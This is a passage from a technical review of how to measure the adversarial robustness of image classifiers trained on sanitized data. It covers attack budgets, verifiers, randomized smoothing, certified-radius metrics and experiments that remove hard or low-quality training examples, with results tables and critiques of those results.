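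Errors in past evaluations are a strong reason to try these things. By February 2019, Carlini and colleagues had cited 17 papers showing that earlier evaluations of defences were wrong or incomplete. Existing attacks broke many of the defences without modification. Croce and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the originally published figure for almost all the models they tested.

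Adaptive testing by a defence's own designers has not been enough either. Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and others, who broke many defences that the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Independent tests are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there was one paper re-examining old defences for every ten proposing new ones. They recommend publishing the code and the trained model so that others can attack it.

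Later results should replace earlier ones in any comparison. If a paper claims 99% accuracy under attack and another group then reduces it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. The same applies to an unsanitized baseline taken from an older paper.

### Choosing the budget

The standard budgets suit models trained to resist perturbations, but can be too large for models that have only been sanitized. The undefended network on RobustBench correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and none of the attacked ones. If a sanitized model also scores 0% under attack, the test cannot show whether sanitization made any difference.

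Torp and colleagues tested four attack sizes and found differences between their models only at the smaller ones. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-152 networks under AutoAttack on one face dataset. BiDO and TL-DMI are two more privacy defences.

| ℓ∞ budget | No defence | BiDO | TL-DMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.0005 | 89.9% | 84.7% | 0% |
| 0.0025 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 0% |
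| 0.031 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.031, the three networks look equally weak. At 0.0005, the undefended network gets nine in ten pictures right and the TL-DMI network gets none right. The first three budgets are below 1/255 (about 0.0039), the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They are useful for comparing models, but an attacker who has to submit such a file could not use these perturbations.

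Even a budget at which the models keep some accuracy may hide a large difference. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them at two ℓ∞ budgets:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on attacks of size 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained on attacks of size 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

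The two adversarially trained networks differ in accuracy by 2 points at an attack budget of 0.1 and by 60 points at 0.2. Durgule also found that their average losses during the attack were similar, and concluded that loss is an unreliable sign of robustness. But the reported losses come from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies are similar too, so the two measures do not conflict at that budget.

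The ranking of the models can change with the budget, so a researcher who picks a budget after seeing the results can easily find one that favours the sanitized model. Researchers should therefore choose several budgets beforehand, including some at which the unsanitized model still classifies a fair share of pictures correctly.

Both models in a comparison should also receive pictures of the same size, because the same ℓ2 budget allows a smaller change per value in a larger picture. Adjusting the budget to allow the same average change per value does not solve this problem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made copies of the same pictures at several resolutions and found that attacks needed a smaller average change as resolution increased.

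### Attacked pictures that mislead people

The standard budgets are meant to be too small to alter what a picture shows, but evidence from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that 8/255 is sometimes too large for CIFAR-10. They took attacked pictures that their best model had misclassified and showed them to people, who could not classify many of them correctly either. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures invalid because the original label no longer describes what is visible.

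Their model's 73.71% accuracy therefore understates how often it gives a reasonable answer. The attack lowered its accuracy by about 20 points from the clean figure. If a quarter of the newly misclassified pictures were invalid, for example, leaving them out would raise the score to about 77.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accuracy grows with computing power, data and network size, and found that it levels off below 100%. They argue that new attacks should account for whether the altered picture is still valid.

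Invalid pictures can also distort a comparison between two models, because the attack makes different pictures for each model and the share that is invalid may differ. The third definition in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' list avoids this by using the correct label of the altered picture, but someone has to decide what that picture shows.

Researchers could show people a random sample of the successful attacks on the sanitized and unsanitized models, without revealing which model each attack targeted. They should also include the unaltered pictures, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and people may struggle to recognize some of them even before an attack.

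## Guarantees and estimates made without an attack

Attacks can miss adversarial perturbations, so some methods don't rely on them. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. Researchers can also add random noise to a model's inputs and prove a robustness guarantee for the majority answer. Other estimates provide no guarantee, but some take little compute and some detect differences that don't show up in accuracy.

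### How a verifier proves an answer safe

The correct class's lead over another class is the amount by which its score exceeds that class's score. If a verifier proves that the lead over every other class stays positive for all permitted inputs, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. There are too many permitted inputs to test one by one, so the verifier passes whole ranges of values through the network.

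The simplest method bounds each unit separately, and the result can be too pessimistic. Suppose a tiny network has one input value x, which is 0 in the original input, and a budget of 1 lets x range from −1 to 1. Two units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the correct class leads by 1.5 − a − b. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out an error. But a and b cannot both be 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

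Better verifiers bound each unit with straight lines that depend on x. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1. The lead is therefore at least 0.5, which proves the answer safe.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, and the bound may fall below zero again. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, then b = 0 and a = x, so the lead is at least 0.5. The lead is also at least 0.5 if x is 0 or less. Even the simplest bounds are enough in each case. Only units whose input could be either positive or negative need splitting, but 20 of them can produce more than a million cases. Verifiers limit the number with a method called branch and bound, which closes a case as soon as its bound is positive and splits only the cases that remain.

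### The networks that verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It had also placed first a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of its 2026 results, where "settled" means that it either proved the answer safe or found an error:

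| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| ResNet, for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Two ResNets, for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Two small vision transformers, for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 cases let the attacker change only a single pixel, whereas the transformer cases let the attacker change every colour value by up to 1/255. The organizers of the transformer and ResNet tests had also removed cases that simple bounds could prove. On the remaining CIFAR-100 cases, a basic tool that never splits a problem into smaller ones proved none of the answers safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 safe.

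A proof also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, a leading tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it in two months. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round their numbers, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the running program.

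### How proofs and errors bracket robust accuracy

Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test inputs per network. The share of inputs it proved safe is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and adding the share on which it ran out of time gives an upper bound.

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved safe | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
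| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
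| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so none of these results shows which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's proved accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could still be more robust. More computing time could narrow the ranges, but the wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 already took more than 16 days of running time in total. A successful attack on a timed-out input would also narrow the range by lowering its upper bound.

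A network can also be easier to verify without being more robust. One of the competition's tests uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The rewritten network has the same robust accuracy, but a verifier with limited time may prove fewer of its answers safe. So if a verifier proves more answers safe for a sanitized model than for the unsanitized one, researchers should check how many inputs timed out on each before concluding that sanitization helped.

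### Randomized smoothing

For networks too large to verify, researchers often use randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Make many copies of the input, typically 100,000, and add separate Gaussian noise of scale σ to every value in each copy.
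2. Run the original classifier on every copy and count how often each class wins.
3. Calculate p, a lower bound on the true chance that the most common class wins, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 0.5, answer with that class and certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. If the model predicts the top class on 99,100 of 100,000 copies, p is about 0.99. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius under the ℓ2 norm is 1.16 for that p and 0.64 for p = 0.9.

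The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes. If noise leaves the input on the correct side with probability p, the input is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. An attacker who moves it that far can place it on the boundary, where noise puts it on each side half the time and the correct class loses its majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no boundary with the same p allows a smaller successful attack, so the radius holds for every classifier.

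The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the deployed sanitized model, which normally classifies each input once, without noise. The deployed model can classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still fail on a tiny perturbation that random noise almost never produces. To benefit from the guarantee, its developers would have to deploy the vote as well, which means running the model many times for each answer. Researchers also train most base classifiers on noisy pictures to help them cope with the noise, so these classifiers differ from the original sanitized model even before smoothing. Smoothing can still test a sanitization method if researchers train one model on noisy copies of the sanitized data and another on noisy copies of the full data, but the result then applies to those two smoothed models.

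Certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p stays slightly below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the limit is about 1.5σ.

The formula is itself a simplification, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, because it treats all the other classes as one rival. A more precise version uses q, an upper bound on the runner-up's chance of winning:

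R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, this certifies a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula gives no certificate. A comparison should use the same formula, number of copies and confidence level for both models.

### The choice of noise

The scale of the noise has a large effect on the results. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least that radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give these figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy pictures:

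| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes part of this loss to the vote shrinking some classes' regions until they vanish as σ grows. The smoothed model's predictions therefore differ increasingly from the original model's.

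The noise used for certification can also differ from the noise used in training. Nandi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.0 and found that certifying it with σ = 0.8 instead of 1.0 raised its average certified radius from 0.492 to 0.531 and its clean accuracy from 45.9% to 47.0%. A sanitized model could gain as much over an unsanitized one just because researchers tuned its noise more carefully.

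### Average certified radius

Average certified radius condenses the whole certified accuracy curve into one number. It is the mean radius over all test inputs, with misclassified inputs and abstentions counted as 0:

average certified radius = (1/N) × the sum of R(x) over the correctly classified inputs,

where N is the number of test inputs. Like the mean distance from an attack, it can reward a model for a few very large values. With σ = 0.5, ten inputs at p = 0.9 have an average radius of 0.64. If another model reaches p = 0.9999 on four inputs and misclassifies the other six, its average is 0.74, although its accuracy is only 40%.

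Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average certified radius if the certifier uses enough noisy copies. They illustrate this by comparing two classifiers, with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always names the same class, and the other is right on 90% of noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same class | Right on 90% of copies |
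| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes hands twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. They found that the leading training methods had improved on easy CIFAR-10 inputs but did worse than plain noisy training on hard ones. Of ten papers that adapted their models and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

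To show how easily the metric rewards this, Sun and colleagues deliberately concentrated on easy inputs. One of their three changes was to discard hard training pictures partway through training, which makes it a form of sanitization. On its own, it had these effects on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Training pictures | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
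| 0.25 | All | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| 0.25 | Hard ones discarded | 0.515 | 81.2% | 69.3% | 53.7% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | All | 0.525 | 65.7% | 54.9% | 42.8% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | Hard ones discarded | 0.627 | 68.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 39.4% |
| 1.0 | All | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% |
| 1.0 | Hard ones discarded | 0.665 | 46.8% | 42.1% | 37.6% | 33.1% |

At σ = 1.0, the average rose by a quarter while accuracy at radius 0 fell by 4.7 points. At the two lower noise levels, discarding hard pictures raised certified accuracy at every radius above 0, so the higher average there reflects a broad improvement. The gain at radius 0 for σ = 0.5 is doubtful, because Sun and colleagues report 68.7% elsewhere for plain noisy training at that noise level. The table also doesn't include a model trained after discarding the same number of pictures at random.

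Nandi and colleagues favour the average radius because misclassified inputs count as 0, so it reflects accuracy as well as robustness. They recommend adjusting the noise until both models have the same clean accuracy, then comparing their averages. That would rule out the comparison between models with 100% and 40% accuracy, but it doesn't remove the bias towards easy inputs. With σ = 0.5, a model with five inputs at p = 0.9999 and five at p = 0.51 has 100% accuracy and an average radius of 0.94. It scores higher than the model with ten inputs at p = 0.9, although half of its inputs have almost no protection.

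Researchers still use the average. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximation of how far it falls when the certifier uses a limited number of copies. Sun and colleagues want researchers to abandon it and report certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius. If the number of copies may vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of p instead. If a sanitized model has a larger share of inputs above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is the more robust of the two smoothed models for any number of copies.

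### The CLEVER score

The CLEVER score estimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation from how steeply the model's class scores change near an input. If the correct class leads by 3 points and the lead can fall by at most 2 points per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the prediction. For a large network the steepest slope is unknown, so CLEVER measures the slope at random nearby inputs and uses statistics to estimate the maximum. The result estimates a lower bound, and it can be too high if the sample misses the steepest places.

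Goodfellow objected that gradient masking makes the score unreliable. According to McCoppin and colleagues, the evidence was a set of successful attacks on models that had not received low scores. For example, if a model rounds its inputs, the slopes at randomly sampled points will probably all be zero, which makes the score infinite even if a small change that crosses a rounding step causes an error.

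CLEVER therefore shares a weakness with the gradient-based attacks it might otherwise be used to check. If both suggest that a sanitized model is more robust, masked gradients could explain both results. Comparing the two is more useful for finding errors in the score. If an attack fools the model with a perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score for that input, the score is wrong for that input, and researchers have reason to distrust it on others.

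### Errors under random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is measured by how often a random perturbation within the budget causes an error. Researchers can estimate this simply by drawing perturbations and counting the errors. If 10,000 draws cause none, the true chance of an error is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

Robustness to random perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. In the linear model described earlier, well-chosen shifts lower the score by about 10.5, while random shifts of the same size typically move it by about 0.03. A lead of 1 would survive any feasible number of random draws, but not the attack. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, cite a 2022 study by Robey and others that found probabilistic and adversarial robustness to be largely uncorrelated.

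The measure is therefore best suited to assessing a sanitized model's robustness to accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise. If the model makes fewer errors on random perturbations but does no better under attack, sanitization has improved only its robustness to noise.

### Adversarial sparsity

If a defence removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input, its robust accuracy is still 0%, because an attacker needs only one that remains. Olivier and Raj propose adversarial sparsity to detect such partial improvements. Their method uses an attack, but restricts where it can search and measures how far the restriction must be loosened before the attack succeeds.

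Under the ℓ2 norm, the procedure picks a random direction and restricts the attack to perturbations of size ε within a certain angle of it. A binary search finds the smallest angle at which the attack works, and sparsity is the average of this angle over about 100 directions. A larger angle means harmful perturbations are harder to find. Under ℓ∞, the procedure starts from a random pattern that shifts every colour value up or down by ε, then counts how many randomly chosen values the attack must be allowed to change to succeed.

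Olivier and Raj measured several CIFAR-10 networks with the same ResNet-18 architecture, at budgets of 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞:

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack | ℓ2 sparsity | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.180 (10°) | 0% | 56.8 values |
| Ordinary, with Mixup | 0% | 0.157 (9°) | 0% | 71.1 values |
| Ordinary, with RICAP | 0% | 0.272 (16°) | 0% | 105 values |
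| Adversarial | 67.3% | 0.553 (32°) | 47.2% | 277 values |

Mixup blends pairs of training pictures, and RICAP combines pieces of several. Accuracy under attack cannot distinguish the three networks trained without attacks, but sparsity shows that RICAP made harmful perturbations harder to find under both norms, while Mixup did so only under ℓ∞. The same test could reveal a small benefit from sanitization when the original and sanitized models both score 0% at the chosen budget. This benefit would not stop an attacker who can search in every direction, but it might slow one with limited control over the input.

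Sparsity is harder to interpret when the models differ in robust accuracy, because Olivier and Raj average it only over inputs on which an attack succeeds. Under ℓ∞, one much larger adversarially trained network had 65.8% accuracy under attack, compared with the ResNet-18's 47.2%, but a sparsity of only 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the inputs with the fewest harmful perturbations. Those inputs then drop out of the average, leaving the more vulnerable ones. Comparing a sanitized and an unsanitized model only on inputs where attacks succeed against both would avoid this problem.

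Masked gradients can also inflate sparsity, since a restricted attack that fails to find a harmful perturbation makes the angle look larger than it is. Sparsity is also only a rough count of harmful perturbations. It can make perturbations clustered in one region look rarer than the same number spread evenly, because most random directions point away from that region. Olivier and Raj assume that the clusters around different models' inputs are of similar size, and leave measuring them to future work.

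## Experiments that remove training examples and compare the measures

Since 2018, several groups have removed hard training examples, trained models on the rest and measured both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Some also removed the same number of examples at random, a control that Liu and colleagues did not include in their experiment. Nearly all the groups used adversarial training, so even their unsanitized models had some robustness at the standard perturbation budgets, which left room for a decrease.

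### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the training program attacks each picture before the model learns from it:

1. The program runs PGD on the picture, within a training budget ε.
2. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.
3. It moves on to the next pictures and attacks the updated model.

In symbols, the program looks for the parameters θ that minimize

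the average over i of max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Researchers call the procedure above PGD training. With ε = 0, it is ordinary training. A common variant, TRADES, trains on the unaltered pictures and adds a penalty when the model's outputs for a picture and its attacked version differ.

Adversarially trained models are prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues. Researchers therefore often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and report the best one.

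Hard examples seem to cause much of the fall. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares models trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures. With PGD training, the model trained on the easiest pictures did not overfit, the one trained on random pictures did, and the one trained on the hardest overfit most severely.

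### Removing low-quality or random examples

The most careful removal experiments are in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. Dong, Liu and Shang ranked training pictures by learning stability, the share of epochs in which the model classifies the picture correctly under attack. A picture classified correctly in 40 of 160 epochs has a learning stability of 0.25. They averaged the rankings from ten training runs and called the lowest-ranked pictures low-quality. Many of these pictures look ambiguous, but the researchers inspected a sample and concluded that wrong labels did not fully explain the low rankings.

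They then removed a growing share of the training set, either at random or starting with the lowest-quality examples, and trained a new model from scratch each time. They tested each model with AutoAttack, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Random removal quickly lowered accuracy under attack. But with PGD training, removing the lowest-quality 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) lowered that accuracy by less than one percentage point.

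This is good evidence that low-quality examples add little robustness. The evidence that removing them makes a model more robust is weaker. These are the results of removing the lowest-quality 20% of CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18:

| Training method and budget | Clean accuracy, all data | Clean accuracy, 20% removed | Under attack, all data | Under attack, 20% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
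| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

Accuracy under attack rose in every row, but by at most 1.45 points, about the margin of error for an unpaired comparison on 10,000 pictures. With PGD training at 8/255, the model lost 1.66 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.12 under attack. The TRADES gain at 8/255 is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the full-data model's accuracy under attack as 48.58%, which would reduce the gain from 1.17 points to 0.77. Clean accuracy fell in three rows but rose in the fourth, contrary to the paper's statement that removal inevitably lowers it.

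The benefit also depended on network size. When Dong and colleagues repeated the 20% removal on deeper and deeper networks, the gain shrank, and removal made a WideResNet-34-10 less robust. They suggest that small networks have more trouble learning to be robust. A sanitization method that makes a small test network more robust could therefore make a larger deployed network less robust.

### Removing hard or easy examples

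Lee and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD training at 8/255. They measured a picture's difficulty by how often the model misclassified it during training, and removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
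| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

They do not name the attack beside these figures, but it was almost certainly adaptive auto attack (A³), because they report the same 51.80% for the full-data model under A³ elsewhere. A³ chooses its starting points based on earlier successes and stops attacking images that look too hard, which saves time.

Removing the hardest pictures raised accuracy under attack by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. The gain is slightly larger than the margin of error from the test sample, and the loss is well outside its margin. But Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the gain could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Removing the easiest pictures shows that the choice of pictures matters, but they did not also remove 10,000 at random, which would show the effect of a typical loss of that size.

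When Lee and colleagues varied the share of pictures removed, the gain peaked near 20% and then declined. In those experiments, they trained every model on the full set until epoch 90 of 110 and only then removed pictures. The models in the table apparently followed the same schedule, so they had already learned from the hard pictures, unlike a model trained from the start on sanitized data.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest pictures before training began. At the end of training, accuracy under A³ was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for the full-data model, and clean accuracy was 85.99%, compared with 86.82%. However, the full-data model in the main experiment reached 51.80% at its best checkpoint. Unless the training schedules differed in some important way, stopping at that checkpoint would have helped the unsanitized model more than removing the pictures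 did.

They also trained a model with those 5,000 pictures kept in the training set but randomly labeled. Its accuracy under attack was 45.67%, close to that of the full-data model, but its clean accuracy fell to 82.31%. The correct labels of the hardest pictures therefore improved accuracy on clean inputs but contributed almost nothing to robustness.

Removing hard pictures also changes the mix of classes, because hard CIFAR-10 pictures come mostly from the bird, cat, deer, dog and frog classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% overall raised accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it to 54.22%. With three other ways of scoring difficulty, removing the hardest 10% of each class left accuracy between 0.01 and 0.11 points below that of the full-data model. These differences are small, but they suggest that much of the gain came from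 changing the class mix.

Lee and colleagues propose softening the labels of the harder pictures instead of removing them, so that training no longer pushes the model towards full confidence on those pictures. With PGD training, this gave 87.13% clean accuracy and 54.03% under A³, compared with 86.44% and 52.56% after removing the hardest 10%.

### When PGD and stronger attacks disagree

Dong and colleagues compared the full CIFAR-10 training set with two reduced sets, one without the lowest-quality 20% and one without a random 20%. They repeated the experiment five times and used several attacks, including one that reuses adversarial images generated using another model.

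| Attack | Full set compared with low-quality removal | Full set compared with random removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 or 1,000 steps | Full set about 2 points higher | Full set higher |
| Square Attack, RayS | Difference smaller than the standard deviation | Full set higher |
| AutoAttack, reused pictures | Full set no better, possibly worse | Full set higher |

Removing low-quality examples lowered robustness by two points when measured with PGD. AutoAttack, which found adversarial perturbations that PGD had missed, showed no such drop. Random removal had a similar effect under both attacks, so a smaller training set does not by itself explain the difference.

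The results of Lee and colleagues show a similar pattern. The next table gives the changes, in percentage points, after they removed the hardest 10% of examples from each of four training sets. STL-10 is a small collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Training set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under A³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.75 | −0.26 | +0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.18 | +0.69 |
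| STL-10 | −0.20 | −1.22 | +0.03 |
| SVHN | −0.28 | +2.64 | +5.67 |

Only the SVHN changes under attack are clearly larger than the margin of error. But on all four datasets, removing examples looked better for robustness under A³ than under PGD, and on three of them measured robustness rose under A³ but fell under PGD.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests why PGD overestimates the robustness of models trained on low-quality pictures. They started with 10,000 high-quality CIFAR-10 pictures and added 500 low-quality aeroplanes, 500 low-quality ships or both. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack barely widened when they added one class, but widened substantially, mostly for ships, when they added both. Adding aeroplanes and horses together had no such effect, and neither did adding more high-quality aeroplanes and ships. Dong and colleagues think that ambiguous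 pictures from two similar-looking classes teach the model to give similar features different labels, and that this makes it harder for PGD to find a path from one class to the other.

### Experiments with little or no gain

Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, removed examples to save time. They used a cheap form of adversarial training with one attack step per picture, and took examples away in the third epoch. Their loss-based method removes equal numbers of pictures with the highest and lowest loss. They trained 30 models for each setting and tested them with AutoAttack. These are the average accuracies under attack:

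| Share removed | MNIST, loss-based | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, loss-based | CIFAR-10, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.05% | 70.05% | 44.59% | 44.59% |
| 20% | 67.43% | 60.77% | 37.84% | 39.63% |
| 60% | 70.11% | 65.50% | 25.32% | 33.54% |

They present the MNIST result at 60% as an increase in robustness over the full set. The increase is 0.06 points, while the standard deviation across individual runs was 7 to 8 points. With 30 runs on each side, the margin of error for the difference is nearly 4 points. The result supports the more modest claim that careful removal can save time on MNIST without an obvious loss.

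On CIFAR-10, loss-based removal did worse than random removal, partly because it also discards easy pictures, whose removal Kaufmann and colleagues found especially harmful. But removing only high-loss pictures was also slightly worse than random removal under attack, which conflicts with the results of Dong and colleagues. The difference may arise because Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the pictures with a single model after very little training, whereas Dong and colleagues averaged ten full training runs. The weaker training attack may also matter, since *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that hard pictures caused severe overfitting with PGD training but not with single-step training.

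Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, removed far fewer pictures. Like Liu and colleagues in 2018, they scored each picture by the probability a model gave to its correct class, but the model had not trained on the picture it was scoring. They split the training set into four parts, trained on three and scored the fourth, and repeated this until every picture had a score. They also tried a second score, based on how the network's internal features for a picture compare with those typical of its class. These are the accuracies under attack for CIFAR-10:

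| Pictures removed | Ranked by probability | Ranked by features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48.42% | 48.42% |
| 100 | 49.02% | 49.05% |
| 200 | 47.06% | 43.94% |
| 300 | 49.52% | 47.32% |
| 400 | 48.72% | 48.85% |
| 500 | 49.74% | 49.78% |
| 600 | 49.03% | 47.75% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that removal improves robustness and that removing 500 pictures works best. But there is no obvious reason why removing 200 pictures should hurt when removing 100 or 300 helps. Repeated runs on the full set had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so if removal had no effect, the best of six runs would still typically score about 0.7 points above average. The observed gain of 1.3 points is larger than that, but the drop to 43.94% suggests that results vary more at some settings than on the full set. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not remove random pictures for comparison.

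Their SVHN results look better, rising from 83.21% to 88.51% when they removed 300 pictures, but both scores are suspiciously high. Lee and colleagues used a larger network with the same nominal budget and measured 52.88% under PGD and 35.20% under A³ for a model trained on all of SVHN. The attack used by Azizmalayeri and colleagues may have missed many adversarial perturbations. If so, the increase could reflect the attack's failures.

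The amount of data also changes the result. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES. They defined the hardest images as those that an adversarially trained model had misclassified in every epoch, which made up 12% of the data.

| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.87% ± 0.10 | 58.57% ± 0.08 |
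| Random 22% | 87.64% ± 0.04 | 58.27% ± 0.05 |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% ± 0.10 | 58.40% ± 0.19 |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% ± 0.10 | 57.40% ± 0.17 |

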